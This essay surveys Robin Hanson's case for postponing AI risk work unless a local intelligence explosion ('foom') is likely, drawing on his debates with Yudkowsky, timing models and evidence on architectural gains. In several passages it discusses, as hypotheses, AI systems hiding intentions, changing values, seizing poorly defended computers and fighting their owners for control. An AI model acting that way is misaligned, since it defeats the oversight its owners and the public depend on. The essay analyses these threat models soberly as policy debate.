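# Robin Hanson's argument that AI risk work should wait unless foom is likely

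## What Hanson claims, and the 2008 debate behind it

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who worked for nine years as a computer researcher before he turned to economics. Since 2008 he has argued in public with people who fear that advanced AI could escape its owners' control and do enormous harm. They want to prevent this in advance, and have considered kill switches, rules that make an AI ask permission before it acts, and ways to give AI systems motives that favour human beings. "AI risk work" means any effort to understand or prevent such harm. "Control" means keeping a system, whether a machine or an organisation, doing what its owners want.

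Hanson thinks most AI risk work is premature. He argues that people should wait until they can examine the kind of systems that worry them, unless "foom" is likely enough to matter and might come soon. Foom is a local intelligence explosion, in which one initially small AI project becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. In August 2017, Hanson wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias that AI risk work done at that time might be worth much less to society if foom is improbable.

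The words "to society" matter because Hanson expects whoever builds an AI system to work on controlling it, just as a firm's owners work on controlling their firm. He asks why everyone else should join in early. He also named one motive for concern that does not depend on foom, which is some people's wish to keep all future generations under the tight control of the present one. He thought this would be very hard to achieve and not obviously worthwhile.

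Hanson gave his plainest account of how much early work he accepts in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts. He expected AI to be a large part of the world when it arrives, and to deserve a fair amount of effort then. Before that, he said, the right amount is "not zero at any time", because somebody has to keep asking whether it is time to do more, and only people who know the subject can ask that well.

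In the same interview, with AI Impacts, he distinguished solving actual problems from thinking in general terms about what might go wrong later. He said that solving problems requires concrete systems that can go wrong, and he had no objection to people working on today's hackers and deepfakes. He thought the general thinking needed few people, and guessed that 100 would probably do, perhaps even 10. At another point he said that a dozen could be fine, and that 100 might be justified if their work also advanced neighbouring subjects such as decision theory, the study of rational choice. The share of attention given to AI risk bothered him more than the number of researchers. He thought that far too many of the people willing to think seriously about the future at all were thinking about AI risk.

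### What counts as foom

In his 2017 post, Hanson described foom as starting with a small team that runs one AI system, both with resources and abilities that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a large innovation in the system's architecture, meaning its overall design rather than its many details or its hardware. The system improves so much that it and the team quickly find several related innovations, which improve it further. Alternatively, the system crosses some threshold of size, and its abilities then grow out of proportion to its scale. Meanwhile, the other teams and their systems improve much less.

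By the end, the one system outperforms everyone else combined in at least one key task. That task might be theft, where the system takes resources from others while guarding its own, or innovation, where it improves its own abilities across a wide range of work. Either advantage lets the project gather resources until it effectively rules the world.

Hanson argues that someone can hold strong beliefs about AI and still reject foom. They may expect machines to become much smarter than humans, expect this to happen soon, and expect a world full of smart machines to grow and innovate far faster than today's economy. None of these beliefs is about how one small project would compare with everybody else, including rival projects with similar machines.

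How plausible that comparison looks depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. He explained it to AI Impacts with a hypothetical forecast in which advanced AI is two centuries away on average. If advanced AI depends on a single discovery that could come in any year, the chance that it comes next year is 1 in 200, which is high enough, for a danger of this size, that someone should act. But if it needs many small advances, good and bad luck even out and the date might move by 10% either way, so there is little reason to worry about next year.

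In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) granted that progress within a narrow technology is often lumpy, but argued that these jumps blend into smoother change across a category as wide as energy or transport. Foom requires a jump that is large relative to mental tasks in general, which he considers an even wider category.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson worked out much of this in argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who at the time shared the blog Overcoming Bias with him. Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. The two traded posts through November and December 2008, and the institute published them in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

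On 18 November Hanson listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed: machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, its impact and risk would be almost without precedent and were "well worth considering now", and some people should be thinking about how to make such machines friendly. So Hanson accepted from the start that the problem deserved study, but disputed how much priority it should have.

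Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". Yudkowsky's published reply to Hanson's post gave no number; it dealt with the origin of the idea, which he credited to the mathematician I. J. Good. If Hanson read him correctly, their estimates differed by at least a factor of ten. Even so, a person could hold the higher estimate and still think that foom will probably not happen.

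Hanson had opened with a parable about a firm called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that help to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without displacing much. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

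Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, because too little of what it produced improved its own ability to produce. He argued that human brains have stayed roughly constant while generating faster and faster technical progress, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own methods of thought would get better at improving itself. He compared this to a bond, whose owner gets steady returns by spending the interest but exponential growth by reinvesting it.

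He gave the idea a mathematical form as well. Moore's Law describes the regular doubling of computing power. Suppose that after *y* units of research time computers run at speed *e*^*y*. If the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, they get through research time at that same speed, so that

d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*),

where *t* is calendar time and *C* is a constant. Each doubling of speed then takes half as long as the one before, and the curve shoots to infinity at the finite date *C*. Yudkowsky did not take the infinity literally. He expected the pattern to last as long as Moore's Law would otherwise have lasted. The lesson he drew was qualitative: a loop of this kind should either die out or explode, since only a finely balanced law of diminishing returns would produce a gentle rise.

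Self-improvement was Yudkowsky's main reason to expect foom, but he had others. He took the small genetic distance between humans and chimpanzees as weak evidence that a few last changes to a mind can bring a huge leap in ability. He also argued that an AI whose progress had slowed to a crawl might take over poorly defended computers on the internet, and that the extra hardware could restart its growth, much as adding uranium to a pile can set off a chain reaction. Finally, he pointed out that processors took two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times.

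Hanson found the growth mathematics unpersuasive. He answered that real economies contain dozens of factors that speed one another up, and that the sum is usually plain exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He expected such a jump, possibly within a century, after which the world economy might double every week to month, so expecting rapid growth did not by itself set him apart from Yudkowsky. "The real sticking point", Hanson wrote, was locality. Yudkowsky's equation does little to support his side on that point, because it describes a whole civilisation whose researchers run on its computers and does not explain why one project should leave the others behind.

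Hanson explained locality by contrasting architecture with content, the many small, separable pieces of knowledge and skill inside a system. If AI systems improve mainly by gathering content, and their developers share standards and trade what they have, the whole industry can improve quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A lone project would need a rapid series of deep architectural insights to do that. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply its power by about a million, and he judged even that "nowhere near enough". Yudkowsky believed nearly the reverse, that intelligence is mostly architecture and architecture is mostly deep insight, and neither had a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

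The exchange ended in December without agreement, though Hanson and Yudkowsky had narrowed one misunderstanding. Hanson had taken foom to mean about sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that he imagined years of work before the critical point, and that a foom lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson said that in that case the world might see the AI after one year and have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for two years. The length of the explosion therefore matters, because a slow one gives outsiders time to respond if they notice it.

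Another of their exchanges matters even if Hanson is right about foom. Yudkowsky observed that it is much easier to argue that no AI will surpass the other AIs than that AIs as a group will not surpass humans, and said that such a group might gain by pushing people aside. Hanson answered that the AIs would rely on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by attacking humans.

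### The 2011 rematch and the later posts

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry did. Hanson opposed it, but began by conceding that "there is a chance he's right" and that somebody ought to be working on that chance.

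Much of the argument was about how far one team can get ahead. Hanson said that when a single idea decides everything, one team may well have it while the others do not. But a team with thirty good ideas usually faces rivals with thirty others, he said, and ideas leak. Yudkowsky objected that organisations willing to put resources into secrecy can keep their ideas secret, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. They also disagreed about what intelligence is. Hanson compared it to the quality of a great city, which comes from thousands of little things, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a particular design and function.

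Before the debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40. Afterwards, it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32, and many more people were undecided. Hanson wrote that the result was probably weak evidence about him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after reading *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asked how one small project could become so much better at innovation than the rest of the world. His 2014 post disputes foom but doesn't say when AI risk work should begin. He drew his conclusion about timing in a post in August 2017.

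By 2022 AI systems could do much more, and some readers urged Hanson to reconsider. In *Foom Update*, published that May, Hanson (2022) replied that foom was possible but unlikely and that recent events had not made it look more likely. A month later, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he addressed the experts who had given up on Yudkowsky's scenario but still treated AI risk as urgent. If progress in AI is not unusually lumpy, he asked them, "why are early efforts at AI control design especially valuable?"

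ChatGPT brought a much larger public into the argument. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) restated his position in March 2023 against people who wanted regulators to slow or stop AI until researchers had learned to control it. The same month, he appeared on the political writer Richard Hanania's podcast. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1%. Hanson gave the same number in 2008, but for the chance that one AI suddenly becomes overwhelmingly powerful, which could happen without ending the world.

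## The argument for waiting, and the exception for foom

Hanson told AI Impacts that people should usually leave a problem until it appears in a substantial form, because by then they will know more and have more to spend. In his view, anyone who wants to start sooner has to explain why early effort would have unusual influence. He supports this with four claims: that control methods depend on details nobody knows yet, that saved money grows, that failures of control mostly hurt the people responsible for the system, and that late repairs are costly but possible.

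### Control depends on details

In *Foom Update*, Hanson imagined someone in the year 1000 trying to work out how to control cars or international courts. He thought such a person could have done little that was useful. He gave AI Impacts more examples, including nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. A medieval thinker might have guessed that rivals sometimes benefit from agreeing not to build a weapon, but could have done nothing with the idea.

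Hanson accepts that engineers plan for accidents that never happen. Nuclear plant designers consider every possible failure, and every pair of failures, then change the design to remove the worst combinations. But they can do this only because they have a design and can ask what would happen if a particular strut broke or pipe burst. Hanson thinks people almost never do useful work of this kind from an abstract description.

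Some historical evidence supports him. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wider scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on their efforts. It checked 20 leads and found no clear example, though six might qualify on further study. None was as clear as AI Impacts' earlier best case, the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. But the search took only 10 to 20 hours, and the shortage of cases may mean that few people tried to act early.

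The year 1000 is also an extreme choice, because it shows that preparation is hopeless many centuries ahead but not how near people must be before it becomes useful. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers from AI Impacts, suggested that advanced AI might resemble the neural networks of 2019, so researchers could already study how to interpret such networks or make them robust. Hanson did not object to that work if the assumption held, but he doubted that those techniques would lead to broad human-level AI within 20 years and thought such AI was at least a century away. His claim about missing details therefore depends partly on his forecast of when AI will arrive.

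### Saved money grows

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson wrote that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. At a 5% annual return after inflation, one dollar becomes $2.65 in 20 years, and people who know more about the problem can then decide how to spend it.

But savings are useless if the danger arrives before anyone spends them. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who does not know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means software with roughly human abilities across a wide range of tasks. Each year the funder can save, pay for safety research, or pay for influence over how AI develops. Spending more in any one year brings diminishing returns, and influence may become more expensive as other groups compete for it.

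Cook and Corlouer found that the best plan usually spends between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital each year. They estimated that real funders were spending at most 3%. The rate was highest when safety was hard to achieve and AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2030. It fell to about 5% when safety was just as hard but AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2050. They favoured this spending even though they assumed the funders' capital was growing by 20% a year at first, much faster than ordinary investments.

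Cook and Corlouer stressed that these results rest on their own guesses about the inputs. They also assumed that early money buys useful research, which Hanson doubts. Still, the model shows how much the case for saving depends on when AI arrives. A funder who is sure that AI is a century away can save with little risk of being too late, but the risk is greater for one who thinks it may be eight years away.

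### Failures mostly hurt the owners

Hanson compared AI systems with organisations in an August 2017 post on Overcoming Bias. Firms, cities and nations are more powerful than individual people and, in his view, smarter, yet they remain largely under control. People can sue a firm that harms them or stop dealing with it, others can shun it, and its rivals can turn governments against it. Its owners could also lose their investment, which gives them good reason to prevent trouble. Outsiders don't need to approve each of an organisation's actions in advance or know its motives in detail to keep it under control.

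Hanson applied the same reasoning to AI in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm, or an army, might do substantial damage before investors or the government could cut off its supplies. But human managers and officers have long staged similar coups, and Hanson sees no reason to worry more about an AI doing so. For technologies that can hurt bystanders, such as cars, planes and nuclear plants, he relies on liability insurance.

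Hanson expects some loss of control to be permanent and tolerable. Leaders of organisations already take some benefits for themselves at the expense of owners and customers. In *AI risk, again*, he wrote that people could tolerate AI managers who took two or four times as much, provided that each venture remained a small part of the world.

Armies are a difficult case for Hanson, because when a government loses control of its army, its citizens and neighbours are in danger too. He largely set war aside in *An Outside View of AI Control*, a second post from 2017, by assuming a world in which technologies of production matter much more than technologies of war and theft. Most of the failures he described there were local, such as customers of an AI matchmaker going on bad dates or investors in a firm with AI managers losing their money. He granted that "local" harms will grow as people coordinate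 on larger scales.

Liability also has limits. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, points out that courts could not enforce damages for a catastrophe, because the award would bankrupt the company or the courts would no longer function. Since a company can't lose more than it owns, liability gives it too little reason to prevent harm that far exceeds its assets.

### Late repairs cost more but remain possible

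In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson concedes that waiting has a drawback, because other parts of a system come to depend on its early design choices, which makes those choices hard to change. But he argues that people can still make the changes when control matters enough. He notes that the first rulers and the first complex firms appeared before anyone had good methods for controlling them, and that it was not too late to work on the problem afterwards. He also expects advanced software to help, since its makers would need ways to keep its many parts in check, and humans could copy what worked.

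The argument for waiting assumes that people will see a problem while they can still act, and then choose the right remedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt both in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt that humans could stop. Any earlier disaster would probably come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. The doubt about remedies is the bigger problem for Hanson's argument, because it applies even if AI improves gradually.

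### Building a field and crying wolf

Some people who accept that the details are missing still want to train researchers now, so that an experienced field exists when AI arrives. Hanson told AI Impacts that the time to build a field is shortly before people need it. If a field takes 20 years to build, work should start about 20 years before the need, and he thought it would be "crazy" to be wrong by a factor of ten. He compared starting that early to founding a field in the year 1000 to study nuclear war. The rule is sensible if people know roughly when they will need the field. Otherwise, they have to weigh the downsides of starting too early against those of starting too late.

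Hanson also fears that early alarms make later ones less believable. Enthusiasts have said for 50 years that it is time to colonise space, and the public has learned to ignore them. He expects people to wait too long once colonisation becomes practical. He thinks AI risk has the same problem, because people have been warning for 70 years or more that the robots are about to arrive.

He distinguished between saying that a type of nuclear plant could break and should be fixed, and saying that a particular pipe will break soon. Someone who makes the second claim loses credibility if the pipe holds. He said a hundred experts could stick to the careful version, but they cannot control what 100,000 fans say. His model of good practice was computer security, where experts give measured and roughly accurate warnings, though he added that most firms ignore them because they have more immediate business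 concerns. Caution may protect the experts' reputation without getting anyone to act. The worry about crying wolf is also a reason to avoid loud campaigns, but it has little bearing on quiet research.

### What to do in the meantime

Hanson would keep a small group of thinkers at work at all times, and he suggested to AI Impacts a tracking system that would show when to do more. Experts could list the hard aspects of various problems and record which ones AI can handle. He had also been studying ratings, collected over 20 years, of how automated about 800 kinds of American jobs were. About 25 mostly mundane job features predicted half of the variation in these ratings, and this had changed little over time. A change in the pattern might show that AI had begun to affect work in a new way. But Hanson acknowledged that the data track ordinary economic effects, not extreme possibilities, so they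 would give poor warning of foom.

Hanson thinks people who still want to spend money early should improve the institutions that control existing organisations, because better institutions would be useful whatever happens. He favours decision markets, in which traders bet on what would follow if an organisation took a particular decision, and futarchy, a form of government that would use such markets to choose policies.

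In 2023 he added a legal proposal, *Foom Liability*, which he offered as a compromise that would help greatly if foom is likely and cost little if it is not. He reasoned that for every AI that escapes and kills everyone, there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would also work to avoid the worst case. They would be liable even if they had been careful, as the owner of a pet tiger is, and would have to carry insurance. The damages would be

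*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed amount above zero and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
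- it stole property from others

If *F* were 2, an accident with all eight signs would cost its owner 256 times as much as one with none.

Yudkowsky responded that he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced such a rule worldwide. Others have since made similar proposals. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the podcast AXRP, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for letting people sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses and wider punitive damages. A response to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom liability*, favours making the most ambitious AI companies insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

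These rules partly answer the objection that nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, since courts would award damages for smaller accidents first. But the rules work only if near misses are common and someone notices them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the most dangerous systems make no clumsy attempts, the accidents that reach court may be a poor guide to the catastrophe.

### Why foom changes the answer

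Foom undermines Hanson's claim that failures mostly hurt the owners, because everyone would suffer and the project's owners would bear only a tiny share of the total loss. Lawsuits, boycotts and political pressure work because the rest of the world is stronger than any one offender. Foom reverses this, and Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that the usual checks might then fail.

Foom would also make late repairs impossible. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson described how an AI that had passed thorough tests might change its values during the explosion, too quickly for its owners to react, or might hide its intentions from them beforehand. Safety would then depend on the AI's initial design. Without foom, he expected the move to an AI economy to take about a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal such problems.

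Foom would also make the arrival of advanced AI harder to predict. In Hanson's example of a single discovery that is 200 years away on average, the chance that it comes within 20 years is about 9.5%. If progress is smooth, that chance is practically zero. Hanson told AI Impacts that people who knew they were only halfway to advanced AI could give much lower odds for the next five years than people who had no idea of their progress. If foom could happen at any time, nobody can safely plan to start work on AI risk just before it.

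Foom makes early work more necessary, but it does not supply the missing details that would make that work more effective. A person could therefore accept that foom is possible and still doubt that anyone can prepare for it.

### How small a chance is small enough to ignore

A simple calculation, which is this report's own and not Hanson's, shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that a dollar of work done now achieves *k* times as much as a dollar of work done *t* years from now. Let *p* be the chance that foom comes before then, and let *S* be how many times larger the loss is in that case than in an ordinary failure of control. Early work helps whether or not foom comes first, so its value is *k*(1 − *p* + *pS*). A saved dollar earns a return of *r* a year, but is useless if foom comes first, so its value is (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)^*t*. Early work is therefore the better choice when

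*k* > (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)^*t* / (1 − *p* + *pS*).

With a 5% return and a wait of 20 years, *k* has to exceed these values:

| Chance that foom comes first (*p*) | Foom 100 times worse (*S* = 100) | Foom 1,000 times worse (*S* = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 0.1% | 2.41 | 1.33 |
| 1% | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Without foom, early work must be 2.65 times as productive as later work to match the growth of savings. With a 1% chance of a foom that is 1,000 times worse than an ordinary failure, early work is worthwhile even if it is only a quarter as productive as later work. A low probability of foom is therefore not enough by itself to justify waiting. Hanson's view that ordinary failures are local strengthens the case for early work here, because a smaller ordinary loss makes *S* larger. But the formula assumes that early work is as useful against foom as against ordinary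 failures. This assumption favors early work, since foom would involve a less familiar kind of system.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a value for *k* in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), three years before Hanson's posts. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats to humanity's survival or future prospects. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. If *k* is 0.1 and *p* is 1%, early research is worthwhile only if foom is more than about 2,500 times worse than an ordinary failure.

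That agrees well with Hanson, but Ord thought that efforts to find a better direction, gain lasting skills or recruit more people are most valuable when they come early. An hour of recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work, and the recruits can turn to whatever problem proves most important. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may collapse or lose its original values. He also noted that some research has to happen in stages, which is a reason to start part of it early, though he was unsure how much weight this deserved. Hanson would build the field only when people are about to need it, whereas Ord would begin decades ahead and leave most of the specialist research until later.

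Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford, thought this left too little for specific research. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he observed that only people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon, while many more will have time to prepare if it comes late. Since the first efforts on a problem usually achieve the most, work on the neglected early case may be worth more than its low probability suggests.

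Cotton-Barratt used estimates from a few colleagues to compare AI within 20 years with AI in the 50 years after that. Their median estimate was that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one. But they expected current work to be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the later case to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these ratios makes extra work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable. When he assumed instead that work done today attracts more work in future, work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable. Only five to eight people supplied each estimate, and the first result reverses if early AI is less than about 7% as likely as later AI. Hanson expected AI to take centuries, so he could have accepted the method without agreeing that the early case deserves priority.

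Hanson's own rule gives less weight to extreme losses. He told AI Impacts that people should divide their effort among future scenarios roughly in proportion to probability, "except with some kicker for extremity of consequences". He wanted the kicker to stay modest because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is, or how much early work could change it, until somebody has explored it in detail, and multiplying two such guesses gives a very uncertain answer. This caution is fair for *S*, which nobody has measured. But if foom has a 1% chance and would be 1,000 times worse than an ordinary failure, it accounts for about ten times as much expected loss as the ordinary case. A strictly proportional rule would give foom 1% of the effort, so how much more it gets depends on the size of the kicker.

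In *AI risk, again*, Hanson also rejected the argument that even a tiny risk of extinction justifies large cuts in AI progress. He feared that such cuts would end progress rather than delay it, and claimed that regulation inspired by nightmare scenarios had kept nuclear power from reaching most of its potential for 70 years. This objection applies to slowing AI down, but not to funding research while AI development continues.

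If Ord's figure of a tenth is right and foom would be 1,000 times worse than an ordinary failure, early research is worthwhile once the chance of foom within the 20 years exceeds about 2.5%. That threshold lies between the estimates Hanson gave in 2008 for himself and for Yudkowsky, though those had no time limit.

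## Whether foom is likely

Hanson explained why he thinks foom is improbable in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 Overcoming Bias post responding to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's book graphs the ability of one machine intelligence project as it climbs past that of a single adult with ordinary technology, and then past that of all humanity combined. After a point Bostrom called "the crossover", the system does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom thought the climb would more likely take minutes to years than decades or centuries. He expected one project to end up ruling the world unless projects had collaborated extensively beforehand.

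Hanson noticed that the graph shows the two human levels as flat lines. Those levels depend on ordinary technology, including all the software on sale, so flat lines mean that the project shares none of its discoveries and that everyone else's tools hardly improve while the project advances. Hanson doubted that one small project could outpace the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can to innovate. He complained that Bostrom analyses the consequences of foom in detail without arguing that people should expect it.

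### Thousands of modules

Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains do these tasks by combining modules, which are specialised parts refined by evolution, and computers do them by combining pieces of software. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To become much better across that range, it needs better versions of thousands of them, and Hanson thought this required far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

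Hanson considered several ways a project might get round this. Better software can help people write still better software, but the project gains little on its rivals if this works nearly as well outside it. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would lose the revenue from selling them. It could specialise in innovation itself, but Hanson doubted that there was much general theory of innovation to find, so the project would have to improve at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He also thought that cheaper hardware drives most progress in software, because good ideas usually have to wait for machines that can run them. In his own years of AI research, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

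Hanson compared believers in foom to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry by himself and uses it to make everyone in town obey him. Industry actually took thousands of inventions, and thousands of people run it in thousands of places.

Hanson made an exception for brain emulations, or ems, which are software copies of particular human brains. An em that almost works is not very useful, so the last step could bring a sudden gain. That step would move a great deal of existing intelligence from humans to machines at once, without anyone inventing it piece by piece.

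One reader of the post objected that the largest changes often come from a new way of using what already exists, such as the shipping container, which reorganised world trade. This is a fair point about speed, but other shippers could use containers too, so the example does not show how one firm could overtake all the others.

The way developers now build AI is a bigger problem for Hanson. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one fairly simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. Improving that process can raise performance on many tasks at once, so nobody has to improve thousands of modules separately. This doesn't affect Hanson's point about feedback, since rivals can train such systems too.

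### How lumpy progress has been

Hanson supports his low estimate with an outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that his best concrete measure of lumpiness was how often researchers cite each paper. Most papers receive few citations, and the most cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of the total. The distribution looks the same in every field, even in mathematics, which people tend to think of as built on a few powerful results.

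Hanson's other example was a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Locomotives improved fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total improvement. He thinks this is typical because a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works.

Citations are weak evidence about foom, however, because an idea that doubles a system's performance might receive as many citations as one that multiplies it by a hundred.

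AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a harder case for Hanson, and he readily called it a lump. But he recalled a blog post that found AlphaGo was ahead of the trend when progress was measured by date, and on trend when it was measured by the computing power devoted to the game. He concluded that progress in AI was no lumpier than it had been over the previous 70 years. The finding is less reassuring about any single project, because if ability follows computing power, a project that suddenly spends far more on it than its rivals can jump ahead of them.

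Large jumps do happen in other technologies. In a separate survey of several dozen technological trends, published in 2020, AI Impacts found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, these cases don't show how common jumps are in general, only that steady progress in the past doesn't guarantee steady progress in the future.

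Hanson's critics also question whether past trends are the right evidence. They argue by analogy that people should judge whether one enormous bomb could end humanity by studying the physics of the explosion, not the history of economic growth. Hanson answered that such critics offer no other basis for estimating rates of progress and appeal only to uncertainty. He conceded to AI Impacts that intelligence might still have a "mother lode", a few very large undiscovered insights. But he saw no good reason to believe in one, because intelligence would have to be simple underneath, and competition between organisms, firms and nations seems to depend on lots of little things.

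### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence of large discoveries. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how much a mind would gain by working to improve its own hardware and algorithms. He argued that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is almost certainly in the algorithms. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into a human one, it would probably have happened much sooner.

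Hanson follows researchers who attribute human success to culture. He told AI Impacts that a human who grew up without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. To accumulate culture, our ancestors had to watch what others did, map it onto their own bodies and move precisely enough to copy it. Later they could also explain things in words. Hanson thinks modest improvements in these abilities took humans past a threshold, and says human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture.

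Two later books favour Hanson's side. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich traces human dominance mainly to how people pass on knowledge. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel shows in *The Human Advantage* that a large primate must spend more than eight hours a day finding and eating food to support its brain. The difficulty of getting enough food may therefore have kept brains small for a long time, which would explain the delay that Yudkowsky attributes to missing algorithms.

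The anatomical evidence is less secure because an important change in the brain could be small enough for anatomists to miss. Hanson himself noted that a program of 100,000 lines may spend 90% of its time on 100 of them. In a brain, the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of the volume, and the equivalent of the other lines would take up little space but still be essential.

Hanson's account also partly supports Yudkowsky, because in it a few modest changes carried one species past a threshold and far ahead of its relatives. After that, however, culture built up slowly, across many people and generations. AI systems already learn from the written record of that culture, so they would need to cross some other threshold. The most obvious candidate is the ability to do AI research without human help.

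### What a better architecture is worth

Hanson told AI Impacts that researchers could study much of this dispute directly. They could build systems with different architectures, vary the effort put into each, and compare the results. A 10% improvement from a better architecture would be worth having, but it would hardly affect when advanced AI arrives or how suddenly. An improvement by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put whoever found it far ahead of everyone else.

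Researchers have since done something similar with language models. The most important architectural change was the move to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas the LSTM, a leading earlier design, processes them one at a time.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues compared 103 transformers with 127 other models. They estimated that the transformer reduced the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 7, and that all algorithmic improvements over nine years, including the transformer, reduced it by a factor of about 20,000. The transformer therefore accounted for about 20% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply together.

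Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a much larger effect. They trained small models and removed improvements one at a time. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a higher one. They extrapolated that the factor was 352 at the computing power developers used in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that was 72% of all the progress they could account for.

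Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated far beyond their largest model, which had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They warn that the exact factor depends heavily on how quickly they assume LSTMs improve with scale. Even so, their direct measurements and the sevenfold estimate from Ho and colleagues are far above 10%. Hanson was wrong if he meant that architecture never makes a large difference. He may still be right that it rarely does, because Gundlach and colleagues found long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

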